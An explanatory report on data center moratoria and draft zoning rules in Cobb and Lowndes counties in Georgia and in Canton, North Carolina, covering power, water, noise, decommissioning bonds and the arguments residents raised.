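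The draft rules would require buildings to be in earth tones such as beige, brown or green. The owner would have to fence the site, and any fence along the property line would have to be decorative metal at least 8 feet high, without barbed or razor wire. Chain-link fencing with such wire could go inside the buffer if neighbors and drivers can't see it. Pipes and power lines would have to cross the buffer at a right angle, which keeps the cleared path short.

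The draft rules would limit lamps to 20 feet above the ground and require them to stand at least four times their height from the property line, so a 20-foot lamp would have to be at least 80 feet away. All their light would have to point downward. Where the site borders homes, the light at ground level couldn't exceed 0.05 footcandles, a twentieth of what a candle casts on a surface a foot away.

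The draft also requires one parking space for each 2,000 square feet of floor area. A building of 980,000 square feet would need 490 spaces. Data centers employ few people for their size, and the county's community development director could allow fewer spaces after reviewing a study of how many the site needs.

### Electricity

A data center in Cobb would have to get all its electricity from off site, except what emergency equipment generates when the outside supply fails. This rule would stop developers from building a power plant on site to avoid the wait for new grid capacity. It would also spare neighbors the noise and exhaust of a plant that runs all day. Taken literally, though, the rule would also ban rooftop solar panels. And it would stop an operator from switching to backup generators on a hot afternoon to relieve the grid, because the outside supply would still be working.

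The rule doesn't reduce the strain on electric utilities that worried the commissioners in February. If anything, it puts the data center's whole demand on the grid. Cobb County sets no megawatt limit and doesn't ask for a letter from the electric utility confirming that it has enough capacity.

The omission could matter for the largest buildings. The county's thresholds of 3 megawatts and 30,000 square feet work out to 100 watts per square foot. At that rate, a 980,000-square-foot data center would use about 98 megawatts, as much as 64,000 homes use. This is a rough illustration, because the thresholds aren't an estimate of typical use and a building full of AI servers could draw considerably more. The county may have left electricity out of its rules because state regulators oversee Georgia Power's plants and rates. The commissioners could still consider a project's electricity demand when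 they vote on its permit.

The draft also contains little about air quality. It limits when operators can run generators, which reduces exhaust, but it sets no emission standards of its own.

### Water and the cost of infrastructure

The water rules are stricter. A developer would have to hire a certified design professional to calculate the project's peak water demand and show that the supply is adequate. The Cobb County Water System would have to approve that analysis and confirm that it has room for the wastewater. It would also decide whether the data center must treat its wastewater before sending it to the sewer, as some factories do.

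The draft would require every data center to use a closed-loop cooling system and would bar it from sending cooling water to the county's sewers except during routine maintenance. But the draft doesn't mention evaporation, so an operator could connect the closed loop to a cooling tower, which evaporates water. The discharge rule discourages towers because they need regular draining, though an operator could argue that draining is routine maintenance. A limit on daily water use or a ban on evaporative towers would close this loophole. Without either, the county would have to rely on the demand analysis and the commissioners' vote to limit water use.

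The draft rules would also require data centers to pay the full cost of any infrastructure improvements they need. This requirement appears under the heading on water infrastructure, so it may cover only pipes, pumps and treatment. It probably doesn't determine who pays for new power plants and transmission lines.

### Paying to remove a data center

Before a data center could open, its owner would have to provide a decommissioning bond, a financial guarantee that the county could use to clear the site if the owner abandoned it. An independent engineer licensed in Georgia would calculate the cost of restoring the land to its condition before development, and the county attorney would have to approve the bond.

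Such a bond protects the county if demand for computing falls or a company goes bankrupt. It also adds to the cost of building, especially for a large data center on formerly wooded land. The county doesn't require anyone to update the amount, so after 20 or 30 years of rising construction costs the bond might no longer cover the work.

### The vote scheduled for October

County commissioners were due to hear about the proposed amendments on September 22, according to 95.5 WSB's *Cobb County considers changes to housing rules and data center limits* (2026). The planning commission, which advises them on zoning, scheduled a public hearing for October 6. East Cobb News reported that the commissioners had scheduled their own hearings for October 13 and 27, with a vote on October 27. The September text is marked as the first version, so the commissioners could still change the numbers before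 the vote.

The data center rules went to the hearings in the same package as a proposal to let homeowners build small second homes in their backyards. Cobb had withdrawn a similar proposal in late 2024 after residents protested, and at least one commissioner, JoAnn Birrell, strongly opposed it.

### Marietta approved a data center during its own pause

The county's pause and draft rules don't apply in Marietta, the county seat, where officials had a proposed data center to decide on. Prime Storage, a self-storage company, wanted to rezone a 10-acre commercial property on Powers Ferry Place, off Delk Road near Interstate 75, and convert an existing storage facility into an 18-megawatt data center, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Marietta weighs concerns over proposed data center*. It would use as much power as about 11,700 homes but is small by metro Atlanta's standards.

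At a council meeting on July 8, 2026, residents spoke against the project, mostly because they feared pollution. The company's representatives promised a closed-loop system that wouldn't use the city's plumbing, along with enclosed generators, a buffer and a 10-foot fence to absorb sound, according to Atlanta Community Press Collective's *Marietta City Council tables approval of new data center* (2026). The council postponed its decision and imposed a six-month moratorium on new applications. One speaker thought the moratorium was necessary but called the council's approach to data center rezonings "dangerous".

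The moratorium covered future applications but not Prime Storage's request, which the city already had. It applied to any application for a site off Bells Ferry Road that was already zoned for a data center. Residents had objected to that site too, although nobody had submitted a proposal for it by August.

In August the council approved the Prime Storage project after more than two hours of discussion, while opponents chanted "Vote them out!" Joseph Goldstein, who represents the area, proposed the conditions for approval. According to East Cobb News' *Marietta City Council approves data center off Delk Road*, they include constant site monitoring, an independent sound study, compliance with the city's existing noise limits, and quieter coolers and generators. Prime Storage also had to agree not to build data centers at its other Marietta locations.

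Some of these conditions resemble Cobb's draft, but the council negotiated them for one project. The same project would have faced more obstacles under the county's draft. At 18 megawatts, it would be well over the threshold, so it would need industrially zoned land and a special permit. If homes bordered the property, the existing building would also have to stand at least 300 feet from them. That could rule out many conversions, because owners can't easily move a building.

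The site is near hotels and apartment buildings in Marietta and subdivisions in unincorporated East Cobb. The county's pause covers those subdivisions, but it couldn't stop a project inside the city. Residents of the subdivisions also can't vote in Marietta's council elections, so any who joined the chant couldn't carry out its threat.

In November, Marietta's city council extended its moratorium on new data center applications through the end of 2027, according to WSB-TV's *Metro Atlanta city extends data center moratorium through end of 2027* (2026). The pause is now due to last almost 18 months, about half a year longer than Cobb's, while the city drafts rules for future requests.

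## Why did Lowndes County residents ask for a pause?

Lowndes County residents had a particular project in mind when they asked for a pause, whereas Cobb County's commissioners acted before any company had proposed a data center there. In July 2025, the Lowndes commissioners rezoned about 719 acres outside Valdosta for light manufacturing, a category in which the county's code allows data centers. The landowner was working with DC BLOX, a data center company, but didn't name the company publicly until February 2026, after the commissioners had passed up their easiest chance to refuse the project by approving the rezoning.

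### The Coleman Road rezoning

The land covers a little over a square mile on Coleman Road, off US 41 and west of the Foxborough subdivision. Pope Langdale III, a local lawyer and businessman, asked the county to rezone it to M-1, for light manufacturing. The request described "a large warehouse type campus" and didn't name the company, according to WTXL's *Data center debate divides Lowndes County neighbors after town hall*.

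The fullest account of the hearings is in *Datacenters meeting, Lowndes County, GA 2026-02-17* (2026), by John Quarterman, the Suwannee Riverkeeper at the river advocacy group WWALS. Quarterman is a critic of the project. On June 30, 2025, the local planning commission heard Langdale speak for the request and many residents speak against it, then voted 4 to 3 to recommend approval with seven conditions. The county commissioners discussed the request at a work session on July 7 and approved it on July 8 with the same conditions.

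Labrada reported the July 8 vote as 4 to 3, but WTXL says it was unanimous. Labrada was probably giving the planning commission's count. Lowndes County (2026) lists the old zoning as commercial and conservation districts in a press release, while WTXL calls the land residential. Part of the land is still in the conservation district, so the area open to manufacturing is smaller than 719 acres.

Several of the seven conditions protect the neighbors. Vehicles can't enter from two residential streets, and all lots must face roads inside the property. A 200-foot strip must stay undisturbed where the northern and southern edges meet residential districts. Lights must not shine directly onto homes. If a new use requires bigger roads, water lines or sewers, the developer has to pay for them.

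The conditions leave much about a data center unrestricted. The noise condition covers loudspeakers and paging systems but not cooling fans or generators, which neighbors of data centers usually hear. No condition limits water use, electricity use or height. The last condition bans prisons, transitional care facilities and kennels with outdoor runs, but not data centers, which the commissioners could have added.

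The commissioners knew that a data center was possible. According to WWALS, one came up in the July 7 discussion as a likely use of the property, and Commissioner Mark Wisenbaker asked that day about the state's reviews of very large projects. Some residents knew too. Labrada reports that a post on the Facebook page of the Lowndes Area Knowledge Exchange, a group that films local government meetings, described the plan in early June 2025. In a later article, Labrada says residents discovered the plan in July, after the rezoning, but the June date fits better with the opposition at the June 30 hearing.

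The complaint about secrecy therefore applies most strongly to the written request, which would have led a resident who read nothing else to expect warehouses. Anyone who followed the meetings closely could have learned what was planned.

Jeff Ford, a neighbor, said during the 2025 hearings that the neighbors appreciated the Langdale family's concern for them, but that nothing prevented the family from selling the land to somebody who cared less. In February 2026, Langdale confirmed that the deal with DC BLOX would be an outright sale.

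### The town meeting on February 17

Opponents formed Lowndes Citizens Against Data Centers in December 2025. On February 17, 2026, they held a town meeting at Valdosta State University with the university's Anthropology Club and a chapter of the Alpha Kappa Alpha sorority. Langdale argued for the project before a mostly hostile audience.

Langdale told them the company was DC BLOX and that its chief executive had promised closed-loop cooling, which would need little water from the county. Langdale said the data center could create up to 400 jobs with an average salary of $135,000, according to WTXL's *Lowndes County citizens push back on potential data centers during town hall*. That would be a payroll of up to $54 million a year. He also predicted so much tax revenue that the county could "probably" eliminate property taxes. Joe Brownlee of Georgia Power also spoke about jobs and tax revenue.

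Langdale was passing on most of these big promises from a company that wanted to buy his land. Four hundred jobs is 16 times the minimum Georgia requires for its sales-tax exemption in a county of this size. It also looks high compared with the estimate of the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, which puts direct employment at dozens to hundreds of workers per data center, WTXL reported in May.

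The tax prediction is harder to judge because nobody had disclosed how much DC BLOX would spend. A complex like the state auditors' $2 billion example could matter to a county like Lowndes, but Langdale gave no numbers to support the much bigger claim about replacing the property tax.

Two speakers had come from Atlanta. Amy Sharma, of the nonprofit Science for Georgia, said the officials who set electricity rates listen to utilities and their lobbyists, while ordinary customers have nobody to speak for them. In her slides, she answered "maybe" to whether data centers could eliminate property taxes and "no" to whether they bring high-tech jobs. She also compared a planned expansion of 14 gigawatts over five years with the 17 gigawatts that Georgia Power had built over a century. State regulators had certified about 9.9 gigawatts two months earlier, so her figure must include other additions.

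Sharma didn't reject data centers altogether, but she wanted counties to set terms for them. She praised parts of a newspaper column supporting data centers, written by Gary Wisenbaker, the commissioner's brother. She agreed that they should be built in suitable places, with full disclosure at the start, and that developers should be responsible for the infrastructure they need. She thought the column should also have asked for long-term contracts and a plan for the end of a data center's life, which Cobb's draft rules address with their decommissioning bond.

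Hannah Baker, of the Sierra Club's Georgia chapter, asked the county to hold a public hearing on a moratorium and then adopt one, so officials would have time to study water, power and infrastructure. Sharma also asked the audience to support Senate Bill 34, the state bill on household electricity costs.

Quarterman wanted evidence, and asked for the cooling system's specifications and the addresses of DC BLOX data centers that residents could visit. The company's website listed 17 locations, but only by city or county. He also warned that a better technology could make today's AI data centers obsolete within a few years, and that the company signing a contract with the county might be a shell with no assets.

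When someone demanded that Langdale get the commissioners to pass an ordinance, Quarterman objected that residents shouldn't want a rich landowner to control the local government. He said they should press for the ordinance themselves. He thanked Langdale and Georgia Power for their openness and disclosed that both sponsor WWALS.

WWALS posted a model ordinance, *Draft Data Center Ordiance v0pt1* (2026), with the meeting materials. The ordinance would ban cryptocurrency mining and require each data center application to include a registered surveyor's survey showing wetlands, streams and floodplains. The survey would be especially useful on Coleman Road, where creeks from Foxborough cross the property to reach the Withlacoochee River.

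### How much power and water would it use?

Neither figure appears to be public. DC BLOX hadn't filed an application, so the county had no plans from which to work them out.

In 2023, the company announced a 216-megawatt campus on 72 acres in Rockdale County, east of Atlanta, with enough power for about 140,000 homes (DC BLOX, 2023). A separate announcement that year was for a 180-megawatt campus on 55 acres in Douglasville (DC BLOX, 2023). The Coleman Road property is ten times the size of the Rockdale site. At the same density, it would have room for about 2,150 megawatts, two-thirds of what OpenAI has contracted for near Savannah.

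That figure is almost certainly too high. The conservation land and the buffers leave less room to build, and developers often buy more land than they use. Even a campus with a tenth of that capacity would be as large as the one in Rockdale.

The water figures that circulated in the debate were general. Labrada wrote that a typical AI data center can use up to 5 million gallons a day, and WTXL reported more than a million. Both figures are plausible only for evaporative cooling. A closed-loop system might need only a hundredth as much.

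If DC BLOX keeps its chief executive's promise, the fear that the data center will drain the aquifer is probably exaggerated. However, the rezoning conditions don't mention cooling, and the county can't hold the company to a promise made to Langdale. Keeping the promise would also somewhat increase the data center's power demand.

### What residents were afraid of

Residents raised water more than any other concern. George Fisher, a former geologist who lives near the site, wanted to be sure the local water would stay safe to drink. He thought Coleman Road was too close to homes, schools and the city, and suggested neighboring Echols County, which has thousands of acres and far fewer people.

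The fear of flooding is more specific to this site. Gretchen Quarterman, a founder of WWALS, told the planning commission in 2025 that Langdale Park, across the Withlacoochee from the property, floods constantly. She said she wasn't necessarily against the rezoning but wanted the river dealt with properly. Roofs and pavement shed rain that woods and fields would absorb, so any large campus there would need good drainage, whether it held servers or warehouses.

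Michael Noll, an organizer of the residents' group and a former Valdosta State professor, worried about noise, light and air pollution from a building that runs all day and night. He mentioned retirees elsewhere who had moved to the countryside for quiet and ended up next to a data center. Still, he thought the best way forward was for planners to work with residents and minimize any harm.

Joel Dion, another organizer, had lost his home in Hurricane Helene and was about to buy a house in Foxborough, but he no longer knew whether he should. A proposal can affect property values in this way before anyone applies for a permit, because a buyer who can't find out what will be built next door may offer less or decide not to buy.

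Dion also wanted an ordinance that would keep utility customers from paying for overbuilding. A county can't do much about that, because the Public Service Commission regulates Georgia Power's rates.

Some residents objected mainly to how the county was making the decision. At a March meeting, Susan Wehling told the commissioners that they treated the landowner as having all the rights and the neighbors as having none, according to WTXL's *Lowndes County neighbors pack commissioner chambers*. The commissioners heard hours of comment that day, with people standing along the walls.

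### The open letter and the county's answer

Several members of the residents' group had planned to continue the discussion at the commissioners' regular meeting on February 24. The board canceled the meeting, citing "a lack of agenda items requiring attention", Labrada reported. On the same day, Cobb County's commissioners approved their pause.

On March 6 the group sent the commissioners an open letter. It asked for a moratorium until the county had a data center ordinance, DC BLOX had signed a community benefit agreement, and officials had addressed a list of concerns, according to Labrada's *Lowndes Residents Urge the County for Transparency*. A community benefit agreement is a contract in which a developer promises specific benefits to nearby residents. The letter also asked for a committee of citizens and officials to work on the rules. The pause would have been open-ended, because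 either DC BLOX or the residents could have prolonged it by not signing the agreement.

The county replied on March 9 that nobody had submitted plans or requested a permit, and that the commissioners hadn't decided whether to allow data centers. They had told staff to study other Georgia communities, visit data centers and review ordinances. The county conceded that its only applicable rules, the general standards for light manufacturing, were "not adequate".

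That concession strengthened the residents' case. The county's code allowed data centers in seven zoning districts, including M-1. The county's press release describes a staff review by the Technical Review Committee but no later vote by the commissioners, although Labrada had reported that the project would still need the board's approval. If the release is right, the county could have received an application at any time and would have had to judge it under rules it considered too weak.

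The county argued that it had other safeguards. A project of this size would trigger a Development of Regional Impact study, a state process that examines effects beyond the county's borders. Staff could also attach conditions on water, noise, buffers and traffic before issuing permits. But it's much easier to defend a noise limit that is already in the code than one that staff write for a single applicant. The study would describe the project's effects, but the county would still need standards to decide which effects were acceptable.

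Dion was grateful for the reply but not reassured. He noted that it didn't mention the joint committee, and he wanted the county to publish its research and a list of the people it was consulting.

On March 31 Quarterman's group started its own petition. WWALS's *Petition* (2026) asked local governments for a moratorium on applications until they had a comprehensive ordinance. It also called for a regional-impact study of any sufficiently large data center and for independent evidence to check companies' claims. This was more practical than the open letter because the county could meet the condition for ending the pause by itself.

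### From town halls to a vote

The opponents held a second town hall at the university in April. WTXL reported that Peter Hubbard, one of the new Democrats on the Public Service Commission, joined the panel.

In May, county manager Paige Dukes said the commissioners shared residents' concerns and that there were more examples of communities that had managed data centers badly than well. She also said the county wasn't approving any permits while it did its research. As far as anyone knew, though, there were no permits to approve, and her assurance didn't stop a company from applying for one.

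By July, signs against data centers had appeared in front yards and along roads across the county, and dozens of people had attended a weekend rally. Fisher told residents to show up, speak and vote. Dukes said the project was still under review and that any action would go through a public process with the commissioners. Since the county had no application, it was presumably reviewing its policy rather than a set of plans.

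In August residents settled on demanding a six-month pause. The county was by then drafting extra standards on water, noise and setbacks, and promised to release them before the commissioners considered them, according to WTXL's *Residents demand moratorium on data center development*. Some people had lost patience with the county, including resident Laura Hannah, who said officials weren't listening to the taxpayers they represented.

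On August 21 the county announced that commissioners would consider a moratorium for the unincorporated area while it wrote a comprehensive ordinance, according to Valdosta Today's *Lowndes County to Consider Data Center Moratorium* (2026). The commissioners approved a 60-day moratorium on August 25, in front of a full chamber. Residents had waited 189 days since the February meeting and were asking for a pause slightly shorter than that.

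WTXL reported that the pause covered permit applications. That was the part that mattered to a company interested in Coleman Road, because the land already had its zoning. Whether a pause can legally apply to such land is a separate question.

The vote also exposed a disagreement among the opponents. Noelle Lundy, a student at Valdosta State, appreciated the pause but told WTXL that the community didn't want the data center at all. Noll had talked about minimizing harm, and Fisher had talked about building it elsewhere. All three could support a moratorium. An ordinance that allows data centers under strict rules might satisfy Noll, but probably not Lundy.

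### Brooks County's three months

Commissioners in Brooks County, just to the west, adopted a three-month moratorium on February 2, two weeks before the meeting in Valdosta. The Withlacoochee River, which runs by the Coleman Road property, forms part of the border between the two counties.

The resolution, as reproduced in WWALS's *Datacenter moratorium* (2026), pauses "data center facilities or operations" so that the commissioners can find out what the safety concerns are and how to regulate them. It doesn't define a data center, list the kinds of permits it covers, or set a schedule for writing rules. The pause would end on May 2 unless the commissioners extended it.

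The dataset *Georgia Moratoria* lists no specific project behind the pause, so Brooks could study the subject without a landowner waiting for an answer. But three months was apparently still too short. On April 29, three days before the end date, the dataset described the study as ongoing and showed no extension.

The 60-day pause in Lowndes County looks optimistic. The commissioners did have a better reason for a short pause, because their staff had been studying data centers since at least March and had already begun drafting.

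### What happened when the 60 days ended

The draft ordinance still wasn't public on October 24, sixty days after August 25. At their October 27 meeting, the commissioners announced that they would release it on November 2, hear residents on November 10 and vote on December 8, according to *Data Center Moratorium Ends, Leaves Residents With Concerns* (Labrada, 2026). That schedule gave residents eight days to read the draft before they could comment.

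The old rules apply during the 45-day gap between the end of the pause and the vote. A company could in principle apply then and argue that the county should use the light manufacturing standards. The six-month pause that residents wanted would have lasted until late February 2027, covering the gap. The commissioners could also have covered it by extending the pause for a few weeks, as Cobb County's commissioners did with their own pause for six months.

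The 26-page draft sets limits on sound, water, buildings and environmental effects, according to *Lowndes Residents Share Opinions on AI Data Center Ordinance* (Labrada, 2026). It would require closed-loop cooling, which would make the promise Langdale relayed in February an obligation. As with Cobb's draft, the water savings depend on whether the rule also covers evaporative towers.

Data centers could be no taller than 40 feet, compared with 50 in Cobb's draft. The cap would make them less visible from Foxborough but would hardly limit how much DC BLOX could build. The company's Rockdale campus has a planned floor area equal to about a quarter of its land, so the land could hold that much space even in single-story buildings.

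The ordinance would allow a data center as the main use of a property only on industrial land. This would be a tighter limit for the county as a whole, since the present code allows data centers in seven districts. But it probably wouldn't keep one off Coleman Road, which has been zoned for light manufacturing since July 2025. The ordinance would also meet only one of the conditions in the residents' March letter, since a community benefit agreement would require a separate contract with DC BLOX.

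The commissioners' last meeting of 2026 is on December 8. If they reject the ordinance or postpone the vote, the standards the county called inadequate in March will still be in force in January.

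## Why did Canton pause data centers and crypto mining?

Canton's aldermen acted much faster than Lowndes County's commissioners. On January 22, 2026, they scheduled a public hearing, and 20 days later they adopted a 12-month moratorium. They were responding to inquiries, a rumor, and the uncertain future of a large industrial site in the center of town. No company had applied to build a data center in Canton.

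### What the mill meant to the town

The paper mill opened in 1908 and made products such as cups and cartons, some for Starbucks and Tropicana. Its last owner, Pactiv Evergreen, announced in March 2023 that it would close the mill within three months. Mayor Zeb Smathers found out the same day through a tip from someone in the mill's offices. On June 8 the workers walked out for the last time while a small crowd applauded, The Assembly reported.

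Canton, a town of about 4,400 residents, lost more than 1,000 jobs and 36% of its tax base when the mill closed, according to a 2026 profile of Smathers in The Assembly. Town manager Lisa Stinnett puts the lost tax revenue at $1.2 million, presumably per year. The water system also lost a huge customer, and Canton recently raised water and sewer rates substantially after years of putting off infrastructure work. Smoky Mountain News reports that Duke Energy, the electric utility, had sold the mill power worth an estimated millions of dollars a month.

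The town didn't collapse, though some people expected it to. Unemployment in Haywood County, which includes Canton, was 3.2% in June 2026, about the same as in March 2023. That figure leaves out anyone who retired or moved away. Smathers has heard that many of the mill workers found other manufacturing jobs, but he knows of no data on where they went. Stinnett said the town gets inquiries about business space every other day, many from small shops interested in Main Street.

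Canton has also received about $153 million in state and federal money to deal with the mill closure and two floods. Much of it was granted for specific purposes, such as water pipes, wastewater treatment and flood maps, so it doesn't replace the yearly tax revenue. Smathers said the town had just "eked by". Canton could afford to turn away an employer in 2026 but still needed a new source of money.

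### A site with good connections and bad floods

In January 2025, Spirtas Worldwide, a demolition and redevelopment firm from St. Louis, bought the mill and other Pactiv property for $3.36 million. The purchase covered more than 700 acres, including a lake, a landfill and a wastewater treatment plant. Smoky Mountain News puts the mill site itself at 185 acres, while chief executive Eric Spirtas says 188.

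The price works out to less than $5,000 an acre, very little for land near an interstate with the utility connections a data center needs, probably because the property needed demolition and cleanup. Demolition began in March 2025 and should take about two years. Visitors on a tour in August 2026 saw large holes where tanks and equipment used to be (Perrotti, 2026, *Tour offers look at shuttered Canton Mill*). Alderman Ralph Hamlett has said the land needs a "massive cleanup" before it is safe again.

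The Pigeon River runs through the mill site. It flooded during two hurricanes in 2004, Tropical Storm Fred in 2021 and Hurricane Helene in 2024, when downtown Canton was under 10 feet of water. Mill workers had marked the height of floods on a column in the basement. Helene's water rose a few feet above the highest mark, a tour guide said. The mill had already closed, so there were fewer oils and chemicals for the water to carry into the river.

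Eric Spirtas told The Assembly that nobody will build anything on the site until the flooding is under control. He wants to work with the Army Corps of Engineers to move earth and improve the river's flow under the streets and railroad tracks. Flooding is a particular risk for a data center because it could ruin expensive equipment and cut off service to users far away.

The site's connections are still attractive. Smathers said most of the companies that contacted the town asked basic questions about its power hookups and water, according to WUNC's *Town of Canton is the latest to consider banning crypto mining* (2026).

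Eric Spirtas is more open to a data center than Smathers, but he says the mill site is too small for a "megacenter". The acreage alone doesn't rule out a large one. DC BLOX's planned campus in Rockdale County, Georgia, would have 3 megawatts per acre. At that density, a 100-megawatt data center would need about 33 acres. Floodplains, cleanup and other planned uses would take up some of the mill site, but there could still be room for a data center that uses as much power as 65,000 homes. It is unclear how much power Duke Energy could supply there.

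### From a rumor to a public hearing

Tom Tomaka, a local resident who had worked for IBM for 25 years, met a Duke Energy business development employee at a social event. The employee told him that someone was planning a data center for the mill site. In December 2025, Tomaka began discussing the plan with a small group. He and Chelsea White-Hoglen, an organizer from nearby Waynesville, then started a group chat for opponents.

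Several companies had also contacted community leaders about the site, and Smathers met with one group from Durham in January. He wouldn't name it, but he said it wasn't Meta, Amazon or Apple. He told The Assembly that the group couldn't answer his questions or point to past successes. That was a reason to doubt this developer, though a more experienced one might have had better answers.

On January 22 the aldermen voted unanimously to hold a hearing on a moratorium, and they moved their regular February meeting forward a day to hold it on February 11. No residents spoke during public comment at the January meeting, according to the Town of Canton's *January 22 2026 Minutes* (2026). Mark Pless, the area's Republican state representative, said he wasn't a fan of moratoriums but supported this one because it gave Canton a chance to know its future.

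Over the next three weeks, opponents held two "teach-ins", one in person and one online, which drew more than 100 people in total. Kathleen Penland-Jones, a real estate broker, wrote a neutral explanation of data centers and moratoriums for people who, like her, hadn't understood the proposal at first, according to 828newsNOW's *Canton to hold public hearing on possible data center moratorium*.

At the hearing on February 11, more than 100 people lined up outside a temporary building with room for 49. The town's offices had been in trailers since the 2021 flood. Police let people in as others left, and those outside listened through a speaker. Nearly four dozen people spoke over about two hours, and only two opposed the moratorium. The board then adopted it unanimously.

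The residents at the hearing probably strengthened the board's position more than they changed it. The aldermen had called the hearing before the crowd formed, and Smathers opened the meeting by describing the board as completely united. Attendance at a hearing is also a poor measure of public opinion, especially after opponents have organized, and some speakers came from elsewhere in the county and don't vote in Canton.

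### What the moratorium covers

The Town of Canton's January proposal would stop the town from accepting, processing or approving development permit applications for data centers, cryptocurrency mines and server farms. The rule applies everywhere in the town's planning and zoning jurisdiction, though Smoky Mountain News reports that its real target was the mill site. A townwide rule prevents a company from moving the same project to another property in Canton.

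The January proposal gave a standard planning reason for the pause, which was to let staff study how these facilities affect public infrastructure, the environment, neighboring land uses and community character, then consider changes to the town's development code. The moratorium also cites the inquiries Canton had received.

Canton's proposal has no minimum size, unlike Durham County's pause, and it lists no exceptions. This makes it simple to apply and leaves no threshold for a developer to stay just below, but it could also block a small data center that serves local businesses. State law protects some projects already under way, although Canton had no known application to protect.

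Twelve months from the vote is February 11, 2027.

### Why the mayor and residents wanted it

Smathers admitted that a data center would enlarge the tax base and bring a limited number of jobs, but he considered data centers "dangerous, unpredictable, and disruptive" because of what they could do to the town's energy, water and way of life. Before the vote, he told Blue Ridge Public Radio that his job was to find ways to say yes to businesses, but not if that harmed Canton's water and natural resources.

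Smathers also worried about national security, hacking and foreign influence. These concerns have little to do with a town's zoning powers, and the January proposal doesn't list them among its purposes. His arguments about water and power fit much better with the rules Canton can write.

The aldermen talked a lot about the mill. Gail Mull had worked there for 30 years and been secretary of its union. She said she couldn't agree to a data center because of her ties to Canton's past and her hopes for its future. Hamlett remembered the Pigeon River as dark and polluted, with white foam, and didn't want future generations to ask why the board hadn't stopped to consider the risks. Kristina Proctor said the board supported business but that Canton was "not a playground" for ideas with uncertain long-term effects.

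This was a natural argument in Canton, where people had seen one industry provide good jobs and pollute the river for decades. However, a data center with closed-loop cooling would discharge very little, while the paper mill's treated wastewater had changed the river's chemistry and temperature. The economic comparison is perhaps better, because Canton had depended on one large company and suffered when it left.

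Tabbitha Ross, a farmer, worried about water for agriculture. She recalled times when the mill's water use had interrupted the town's supply, and asked how a data center would have enough water if the mill didn't, WFAE reported. How much water a data center needs depends mostly on its cooling system, and there was no specific project to examine.

Randall Barnes, of Waynesville, estimated that a 100-megawatt data center would employ only about 45 people. If he is right, Canton would need more than 20 such data centers to replace the mill's jobs, more than the site could hold. Barnes also thought much of the AI and cryptocurrency industry was a bubble that would leave obsolete buildings. Anthony Rickman, a former mill worker, wanted light industry or another business that would create jobs.

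### The environmental groups' letter

Two environmental groups, MountainTrue and the Southern Environmental Law Center, sent a letter supporting the moratorium, and a MountainTrue official read from it at the hearing. In the letter, the groups warned of high water use, constant noise, air pollution from power generation, few local jobs, and heat that could increase the risk of fire (MountainTrue, 2026).

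The groups' evidence for these effects is thin. They cite a CNN story about noise and two advocacy reports, one by the Southern Environmental Law Center itself. The other, by Earthjustice and the Sierra Club, is the letter's only source for its claims about jobs and fire. Those claims may also be true of data centers, but the report can't establish that because it is about cryptocurrency mining.

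The letter's stronger argument is about the site. Canton has only one property like this, and a data center could use up the land and connections that other employers would need. Haywood County Commissioner Tommy Long, another former mill worker, similarly argued that if one data center took most of the site's power, little would be left for other development.

The groups also want to protect the Pigeon River, whose wildlife recovered quickly after the mill stopped discharging into it. The recovery supports strict rules on water and discharge, though it doesn't show that every data center would harm the river.

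### The case for a data center

The two speakers against the moratorium were a mother and son. Jared Black, a union electrician from Canton, works at a Facebook data center in Forest City, about an hour's drive away. He disputed the claim that data centers don't create jobs and said the parking lot there is "pretty full" when he arrives in the morning. However, some of those cars may belong to contractors rather than permanent employees.

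Robin Black, an accountant, wanted more industry at the mill and thought decades of pollution had made the land unsuitable for homes. If she is right, a data center has an advantage over housing because nobody would live in it. She also hoped a large new water customer would keep her rates from rising sharply again.

Her hope about water rates conflicts with developers' usual assurance that their data centers will use little water. A data center with closed-loop cooling would pay the town little for water. One with evaporative cooling could help spread the cost of the water system, but it would also add to Ross's concern about supply.

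Property tax is probably the best argument for a data center in Canton. The Hendersonville Lightning reports that one complex in Rutherford County brings that county more than $1 million a year in taxes. That is close to the $1.2 million Canton lost, although the town's revenue would depend on its own tax rate and the project's value.

Opponents often point to the tax breaks that data centers receive. Governor Josh Stein estimates that sales tax exemptions would save the owners $450 million a year if companies built every data center proposed in North Carolina. But a data center would still owe Canton property tax, so turning one away would mean giving up revenue. Smathers told The Assembly that more money wasn't worth "a destructive force".

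### The mines in Cherokee County

Much of western North Carolina's opposition to data centers comes from experience with cryptocurrency mines in Cherokee County, at the state's western tip. The county has three, in Marble, Ranger and on Harshaw Road in Murphy. Rebecca and Tom Lash live near one that was built in Murphy in 2021 on what had been a quiet pasture with power lines, according to Public Radio East (2026). They now hear a steady electric hum.

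The Cherokee Scout reported that people can hear the Harshaw Road mine from miles away and that the Marble mine is the only one of the three inside a building. Marble's neighbors still hear it, but locals consider it less of a nuisance than the two smaller, open-air mines. When it shut down for a while to take deliveries of equipment, one neighbor found the silence startling.

Unlike the open-air mines, a modern data center in Canton would have walls, and it could have quieter cooling equipment. The mines show how bad the noise can get when a county has no effective rules, but they are weaker evidence of how an enclosed data center would sound under a strict noise limit.

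Core Scientific, a Texas company, bought the Marble site in 2017. When the county's moratorium took effect, the company had invested more than $65 million there and employed just over 30 people full time, at an average wage of $57,926. That is more than $2 million invested per job. The site has since grown to 104 megawatts, according to the Cherokee Scout, and includes a 250,000-square-foot building.

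In October 2023, Cherokee County's commissioners paused new mines and other high-impact facilities, including gravel pits and nuclear waste dumps, for a year. Core Scientific objected that the moratorium was vague and would block improvements it needed for safety and operations. At some point the board's attorney advised that such a rule would be unenforceable, and the commissioners let it expire. Many residents apparently learned this only at a candidates' forum on February 5, 2026, six days before Canton's vote, according to the Cherokee Scout.

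By then, Core Scientific was converting the Marble mine to run AI. Grist explains that the conversion makes commercial sense because the site already had a large power supply, cooling and buildings for thousands of computers. AI can also earn up to 25 times as much as bitcoin for the same electricity, according to an industry estimate in the Cherokee Scout.

The town of Murphy had banned new cryptocurrency mines inside its limits, but the ban didn't stop existing mines from changing their business. Canton avoided part of this problem by including data centers, server farms and mines in the same moratorium, so a developer there can't open a mine now and turn it into an AI data center later.

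Cherokee County officials had also expected the power supply to limit the industry. County manager Randy Wiggins once told commissioners that the county had a "de facto" moratorium on new crypto mines because it had no electricity to spare, according to the Cherokee Scout. But in November 2026, officials were again trying to limit data centers while residents worried about another possible project, according to *In Cherokee County, officials are racing to limit data centers* (Myers, 2026).

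### What Canton's neighbors did

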